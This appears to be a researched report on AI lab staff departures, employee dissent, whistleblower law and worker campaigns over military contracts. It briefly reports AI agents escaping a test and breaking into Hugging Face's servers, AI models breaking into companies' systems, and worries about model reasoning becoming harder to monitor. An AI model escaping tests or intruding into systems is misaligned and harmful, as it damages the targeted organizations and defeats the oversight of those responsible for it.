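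Anthropic began as a group departure from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. One of them was Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI did not fall behind in the short run, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 four months later. But the departures eventually gave it a strong competitor. In August 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) named OpenAI and "especially" Anthropic as the leaders Musk was trying to catch.

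OpenAI lost even more of its senior people in 2024. When John Schulman left for Anthropic that August, only three of the eleven founders remained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Jan Leike had also gone to Anthropic, and Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence. Murati resigned in September and later started Thinking Machines Lab. These departures badly weakened OpenAI's long-term safety research, but there is little sign that they slowed its model development. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which scores 149 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, compared with 140 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier. The two companies' models were not tested under identical conditions, so the gap could be smaller, but OpenAI was clearly still at the frontier.

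xAI is the best case for the view that losing founders hurts. Musk started it in 2023 with eleven others, and at least half of the twelve had left by February 2026. They scattered: Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI, for example, and Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm. In August 2026, according to reporting that Pearl relays, Musk told staff that xAI had "fallen behind". He was addressing the employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that his company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion to help him catch up. xAI had one of the largest AI data centers in the world, so it was not short of computing power. But we can't tell how much its founders' departures caused its problems and how much its problems drove them out.

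Thinking Machines Lab, for which Murati had raised about $2 billion by July 2025, had fewer resources to absorb departures. In January 2026 its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, stepped down in July 2026 because of stress and illness. Within days she was back at OpenAI, where she would work on having AI improve itself, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). By then only two of the six co-founders remained and 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to 虎嗅's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026).

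Fortune took the January departures as a sign that new labs struggle to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A start-up with a few dozen researchers may have only one person who understands a particular part of its system, whereas OpenAI probably has several. OpenAI did not keep all its recruits for long, either. In August 2026, Metz moved to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*) and Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind (机器之心, 2026, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了*). The second article's headline describes Zoph as having been fired from Thinking Machines. If that is right, the firing did little harm to his career, since two of the top three labs hired him within eight months.

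It is too early to judge DeepMind's losses of 2026. Besides Jumper and Shazeer, it lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years. He left in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Thirteen of the 29 AlphaFold2 authors have now left, but DeepMind had also moved most of the 29 to other projects, so both resignations and reassignments broke up the team.

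The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built models that compete with those of the leading American labs, and Fortune points out that they do not hire from the same pool of people as the American labs. So the famous researchers in San Francisco and London are scarce partly because the labs there keep bidding for one another's staff. Other people can learn the work, but a lab that has just lost its team may not have time to wait for them.

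### People and computing power

A lab could try to make up for lost researchers by buying more chips. Whether that works depends on how much of AI's progress comes from better methods and how much from more computing power.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer replied to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist about limiting the speed of AI development. His reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives rare internal evidence that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Claude needed. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*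 (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its error on this task is called pretraining loss. They then train it further by rewarding good answers, which is called reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from what Anthropic's researchers did after pretraining. A rival with more chips but without their methods could not have counted on getting the same results.

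Computing power may still matter as much as people. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of it, and so do the experiments researchers run to find out which methods work. According to IT之家, McCandlish also stressed that computing remains an important foundation of AI research and development.

The two are better understood as inputs that need each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts this in a formula he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The speed of software progress is proportional to

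labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labor here means all research work, by people or AI. If people do the work and computing stays the same, the formula gives the following results when some of them leave.

| Share of research labor lost | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% of the old speed |
| 20% | 88% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 97% | 15% |

A lab that loses half of its researchers could restore its old speed by using 2.3 times as much computing for research. Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 2.3-fold increase would take about seven months. A lab that loses 97% of its researchers would need about 73 times as much computing for research, which no company could buy in a reasonable time.

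The formula probably understates the damage to a lab in the bottom row. It treats researchers as interchangeable, but the remaining 3% might not know how to run a large training job. It also ignores what the people who leave do next.

### When leaving stops the work

A researcher who quits one lab for another usually continues the same kind of work. Metz and Zoph changed employers twice in a year, but their moves did not reduce the number of people training frontier models. An employee who wants to slow AI development achieves little by joining a competitor, and she may speed up the competitor more than she slows her old lab. Leaving the field does more, but someone else will usually take her place, and the effect is then limited to the time needed to find a replacement and the difference in ability between them.

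A departure is more likely to stop work that the lab's managers did not much want done. OpenAI needed no persuading to replace the people who trained its next model, but it disbanded the Superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike left. Some safety work still moved to another lab. Schulman, for example, gave a deeper focus on alignment as a reason for going to Anthropic. A safety researcher's resignation can therefore reduce safety work at one lab by more than it does across the industry, but the loss still matters if that lab builds the most dangerous model.

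The number of people who leave doesn't fully explain why a mass exit is different from steady departures. Suppose a lab has 600 researchers and needs six months to find and train each replacement. If ten people leave every month for a year, the lab loses 120 people and eventually 720 person-months of work. By this arithmetic, it would lose the same amount of work if all 120 left on 1 January.

When people leave a few at a time, they can hand over their work first, and new recruits can learn from those who stay. If 580 of the 600 leave together, the remaining 20 have to keep the existing systems running, interview hundreds of candidates and train the new hires. Replacement might then take years rather than six months.

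One good researcher can find a new job in days, but few companies can take on 700 people at once. Jones noticed that when Salesforce courted OpenAI's researchers in November 2023, its own AI research team had been advertising just four jobs and two internships. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could offer everyone a job. A mass exit breaks up the team and stops its work for a time unless an employer like that can take everyone, in which case the work moves almost intact.

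Employees who threaten to leave together can also give their employer a single set of demands to meet. OpenAI's directors could keep hundreds of people by meeting one short list. Google had no such option in the summer of 2026, when Shazeer left for OpenAI, Jumper for Anthropic and Dean for his own start-up, because probably no single concession would have kept all three.

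## What happens to employees who speak out or leave in protest?

Employees who leave in protest, or stay and object, may lose unvested shares, their job or the trust of future employers. Until May 2024, anyone who left OpenAI and criticized it also risked losing vested shares. Employees who move to a rival for better pay, by contrast, usually have an offer before they resign.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to discontent, leaving (exit) and staying to object (voice). He argued that managers take voice more seriously when exit is a real possibility. But the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, so fewer remain to object. OpenAI's exit agreements made this worse by also silencing people after they left.

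### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them for life from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of her report that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced.

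OpenAI's termination letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but in return for silence OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. The company that held the staff's equity also had wide powers to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. A former employee excluded from tender offers could own valuable shares but have no way to turn them into cash.

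Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, quit because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk to Piper about terms that those who had signed could not mention.

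Altman responded the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to Business Insider. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Gizmodo took them as a sign that he did know, though his signature does not prove that he read every clause. OpenAI's chief operating officer and chief strategy officer had also signed some of the exit paperwork, so senior management was responsible for the practice.

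Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people from existing promises not to disparage the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. In June it agreed to treat current and former employees alike in share sales.

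OpenAI's staff won this dispute in about a week, without a public petition or a threat to resign. Nearly every employee expects to leave one day, so the clause put almost everyone's savings at risk, including those of people with no complaint about safety. It could also hurt recruiting, because candidates would value their shares less if the company could take them back. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threatening to take back shares "egregious and unusual". OpenAI also gave up little by renouncing this power, since it maintained that it had never used it.

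The win was therefore mainly commercial, since it protected money that employees had earned. It also had a safety benefit, because people who left over safety could now explain why without risking their savings. Some of them did so within weeks, and in 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to let them oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests that the company's retreat in May had not reassured them.

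The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks the signers feared were not illegal. The signers asked AI companies for four commitments.

| Request | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | OpenAI had dropped its clause in May; Anthropic put a similar promise in its safety policy that October |
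| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body | California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but not one that leads to an independent body |
| A culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Researchers at several labs criticize company strategy openly on X, but by custom rather than by right |
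| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No frontier lab is known to have agreed |

The last request was the most demanding. Accepting it would let each employee judge when the internal channels had failed and which secrets the public needed to know. An employee who judged badly could help a competitor, or help someone misuse a model. But if companies refuse, they alone decide what outsiders learn about their failures. The signers proposed that employees try the anonymous channels first and publish only as a last resort. That depends on companies providing those channels, as the second request asked, and they have done so only in part.

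### What labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machine-shop workers in Baltimore who had walked out because their shop was bitterly cold. Employees at an AI lab who jointly protested about pay or working hours would have similar protection.

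The act is much less useful for protests about AI risk. It protects group action, so it usually doesn't cover someone who objects alone and on nobody else's behalf. The protest must also have some connection to the employees' interests as employees. Danger to the public may be too remote from those interests unless the protesters can link it to their own working conditions, for example by objecting to an order to skip safety tests they are responsible for.

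It is also doubtful that the law protects protests about who runs a company. Courts and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, generally treat the choice of executives as management's business. They protect employees who protest about a boss mainly when that person directly affects their working conditions. Signers of the November 2023 letter could have argued that Altman's dismissal endangered their jobs and their share sale, and OpenAI's directors could have replied that employees have no legal say in who is chief executive. Nobody had to decide the question, because the directors gave way before punishing anyone.

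Supervisors have no protection under the National Labor Relations Act, and in 1974 the Supreme Court also excluded managers who make company policy. Murati could not have relied on the act in November 2023, and many senior researchers who lead teams probably couldn't either. So a company can often legally fire its most influential employees for signing a letter.

Even ordinary employees can lose protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of broadcasting technicians in North Carolina who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programs but didn't mention the dispute. A researcher who posts that her employer's models endanger the public, without mentioning working conditions, is in a similar position.

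In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could not offer ordinary staff severance agreements with broad gag clauses, but OpenAI kept its exit terms for another fifteen months, until Piper's report. Employees can file a complaint with the board, but they may wait years for a result, and the usual remedies are reinstatement and lost pay, not punitive damages.

### Whistleblower law

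California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its special protections apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model, which then injures someone.

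A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

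If the company punishes an employee who made a report, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can temporarily block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff.

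Critics consider the law too narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers narrowed eligibility in late amendments. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law excludes contractors, outside auditors and most of the companies' own staff. She also considers the 50-casualty threshold arbitrary and hard to prove, and notes that the law does not spell out back pay or damages.

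The threshold does not apply to someone who reports a violation of SB 53, so it matters less than this criticism suggests. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that her company broke its own rules without having to predict any deaths. Employees outside the covered group can also report such violations under California's general whistleblower law. But a company can avoid this kind of report by promising little in its framework, and SB 53 does not protect anyone who takes a warning to the press or posts it online.

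Congress has considered broader rules. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also has a whistleblower section. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August. They preferred Grassley's version and noted that it would bar clauses that force disputes into private arbitration.

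The table shows roughly how these rules would apply to five kinds of dissent. A court could disagree, especially about the labor law.

| What employees do | Federal labor law | SB 53 | Grassley's bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers jointly protest a canceled share sale | Probably protected | No | No |
| Hundreds threaten to quit unless a dismissed chief executive returns | Doubtful | No | No |
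| A safety evaluator warns a federal agency of a catastrophic risk | Probably not | Protected | Protected |
| A researcher who trains models gives the same warning | Probably not | No special protection; general state law covers reports of illegal conduct | Protected |
| Either of them posts the warning online | Probably not | No | Probably not |

Even when an employee is protected, the company can dispute why she was fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said publicly that her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of objecting can tell who is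 right.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

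He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to behave worse. The complaint about Anthropic is harder to answer with better safety research, because he was objecting to the company's reason for competing at all.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that "the more senior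 the employee, the more concerned they are" and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, responded mildly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on paddo's personal blog, quotes him as writing, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also published a plan to keep building. Three weeks later, Curi still described Coxon's supporters as working inside Anthropic, and there is no report that the company disciplined any of them.

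Coxon did lose equity by leaving, because he resigned two months before it was due to vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the equity may have been worth a great deal. The loss made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising, as skeptics often do with talk of extinction from AI companies, because an employee who wanted to promote Anthropic's shares would have stayed until their own vested.

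Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill motivated largely by Coxon's resignation. That claim came from unnamed people close to the negotiations. The senators also had other reasons to act, since AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer. In October the speaker of New York's City Council, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify alongside AI company representatives at a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

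Coxon's exit seems to have made his colleagues' voice more effective, as Hirschman's argument would predict. Hubinger's estimate backed up a resignation that millions of people were reading about. At another time, it might have passed as one researcher's opinion. Anthropic could tolerate these statements fairly easily, because Hubinger and Marks revealed no trade secrets and demanded nothing specific, and their chief executive had long warned of the same dangers. Their experience is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat employees who tried to stop a particular model.

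### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, both researchers, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees later adopted in a petition on slowing AI development.

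OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, it wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

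By then the three had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations one person at a time. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on working with outsiders, but that staff were developing those policies "in real time" because the investigation had no precedent. Korbak added on X that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job."

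Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Developers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and some new designs would make that reasoning harder to read. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and top executives as he did it, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

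OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

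All three denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model and concerns about monitoring it. They argued that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about the sharing of a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni exchanged information with outsiders and that Wang opened an executive's message. They disagree about whether the three had permission and how clear the rules were. OpenAI wrote of "clear policies", while the researchers described policies that were still being developed. OpenAI could support its account by publishing the relevant rules and the dates it adopted them, which would not reveal any secrets about its models.

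Some evidence counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to punish concern about safety. Hundreds of employees had signed the petition on pacing, and OpenAI is not known to have fired anyone for signing. Altman had also publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, as the researchers noted in their own letter. In its reply to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, although Korbak's account contradicts this. The researchers still feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR.

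Other evidence favors the researchers. Their work gave outsiders a closer view of OpenAI's problems, and the company dismissed all three at once for reasons they describe as unrelated. It gave Korbak no written explanation, and Wang wrote that other employees had also been "pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In their joint letter, the researchers are more cautious. They defend their conduct but focus on how the firings affected colleagues, who now had to guess what was allowed. That effect could be serious even if OpenAI's investigation was honest.

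The letter made three recommendations:

- that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside auditors access similar to an employee's;
- that it avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor;
- that it reaffirm its open culture and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

SB 53 may not help the three researchers much, although Korbak and Balesni probably met its definition of covered employees. The law protects disclosures to authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. They could cite concerns they raised with managers or directors, but they would have to show that those concerns contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would reply that it dismissed them for how they handled information.

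The researchers closed their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now". By mid-October there was no public sign of a threat to resign like the one made on Altman's behalf.

### What protects a dissenter

To compare the possible protections, suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks she has a 10% chance of being fired if she publicly criticizes her company. These figures are invented. Each row after the first applies one protection on its own.

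| Protection | Effect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% chance of losing $3 million | $300,000 |
| Law | One chance in four of recovering the full amount in court | $225,000 |
| Reputation | Firing her would look bad, so the chance of dismissal falls to 5% | $150,000 |
| A rival's job offer | The new employer replaces 80% of the shares | $60,000 |
| Numbers | Hundreds sign the same statement, so the chance of dismissal falls to 1% | $30,000 |

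The assumed low odds of winning in court make legal protection look weak here, but the assumption is reasonable. Most forms of public dissent have no clear legal protection, and an employee who is protected must still disprove the company's explanation for its actions. A federal law like the one Grassley proposed would improve her chances, though mainly if she took her concerns to the authorities rather than the public.

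A rival's job offer helps an employee more because it arrives quickly and doesn't require her to prove anything. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he publicly criticized OpenAI in 2024. But a program manager or policy specialist will usually have fewer offers than someone who can train a frontier model. An accusation of mishandling secrets, even a false one, could also deter a new employer.

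An outside offer is of little use to someone like Coxon, who thinks the leading companies are all behaving recklessly. He could have recovered much of his lost equity by joining another lab, but he would have rejoined the race he had just condemned. Acting alongside many colleagues and having a good reputation help protect employees who stay, as Hubinger and Marks did, but neither could have reduced Coxon's loss, because resigning made it certain.

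Speaking out as a group protects employees best when hundreds of them can openly make the same complaint, such as one about a threat to everyone's shares. Staff who investigate incidents or work with outside auditors can't easily get this protection, because much of what they know is confidential and few colleagues know it too. They depend more on written rules about what they may share and with whom. The three OpenAI researchers asked for such rules only after they had lost their jobs.

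## Could employees limit military use of their companies' models in 2026?

In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google tried to stop the US military from using their companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. They had almost no success at Google and some at OpenAI, which tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract within three days of agreeing to it.

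The campaigns grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their contract ruled out both uses for Anthropic's model, Claude, but in February the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful use", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused. The administration canceled Anthropic's government contracts and labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously given only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March. The word "lawful" mattered because American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system combine it. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this amounted in practice to mass surveillance.

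### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, employees of both companies were signing the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their reasoning that this could work only while neither company knew where the other stood. They meant the public list of signatories from both companies to remove that uncertainty.

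The organizers did not work for any AI company. They checked that each signer was a current employee but let signers withhold their names, and about half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The first two counts below come from Axios and Engadget. The third comes from a weaker source, a screenshot of the letter's website in Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

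| Date | Google signers | OpenAI signers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | More than 160 | More than 40 |
| 27 February | Almost 400 | More than 50 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 |

The total number of signers was close to 900 by 10 March and later almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, so its 573 signers were about 0.3% of its staff. Many of those employees sell advertising or run data centers, so the share among AI researchers must have been much higher. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, so its 93 signers were about 2%.

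Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had another supplier, because Musk's xAI had agreed earlier that week to provide models for classified work.

### OpenAI's contract

On the day of Anthropic's deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

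OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allowed use for "all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic had rejected. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, gives the main clauses. One barred the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It did not cover weapons for which neither the law nor the Pentagon's own rules required human control. Another barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

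OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because they did not depend on wording alone. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on a drone or other weapon, and would keep OpenAI's safety filters. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also help oversee the models' use.

Some OpenAI employees defended the agreement, including Katrina Mulligan, the head of national security partnerships, and Boaz Barak, who works on safety and publicly said that it did not permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes both and disagrees with them. The published wording gave Barak little support because it covered only "private information". As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out, that would have left out location records and browsing histories that anyone can buy. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the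 original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

Altman renegotiated the contract with Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. On 2 March, OpenAI published two new clauses that forbid intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

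Employees probably deserve part of the credit. Some had questioned the deal in public, and Altman first explained his mistake in an internal post to staff, writing that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But OpenAI was also losing customers. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* describes users canceling their accounts and moving to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Axios' sources spoke of "widespread backlash" without distinguishing staff from customers and outside critics.

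The changes suggest that customers influenced OpenAI at least as much as employees did. Employees had asked for limits on surveillance and weapons, but OpenAI changed only the surveillance terms, which were more likely to worry American users. The Pentagon may also have found surveillance easier to concede. One of its officials told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

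The amended clauses are still ambiguous. They cover "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and a court would have to decide what those words mean when an analyst searches a large foreign data set that also contains Americans' records. Brown welcomed the change but said that people should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, was not satisfied with the revision and resigned a few days later. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization, writing that these were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also praised Altman and the team. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026), that its red lines were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", a simpler promise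 than the one in its contract. OpenAI has announced no further change in response to her departure.

### The court brief

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic in court on 9 March, hours after it sued. They filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their view of a case. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized the brief. The signers argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness.

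The brief's best-known signer was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models. He and the others signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers. But it put a senior Google executive on record opposing the government's treatment of Anthropic while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon.

### How Google came to sign

Dean signed partly because of Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team who spent months trying to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed employee account of how such a campaign works. It gives only his side, and he is openly angry with several of the people in it.

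Turner started in January with a different aim, ending Google's cloud contracts with immigration enforcement agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He judged that a mass resignation would also fail, even if he could organize one, because Google would hardly care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers. He thought a few stars who were hard to replace could change its mind. He thought he might need ten of them, or perhaps only Dean, who had publicly criticized immigration enforcement and had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

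When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner posted a call to support it in a DeepMind discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google frowned on organizing in large internal channels, so he wrote privately to those who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites a New York Times report of more than 100 signatures, which was presumably based on an earlier count.

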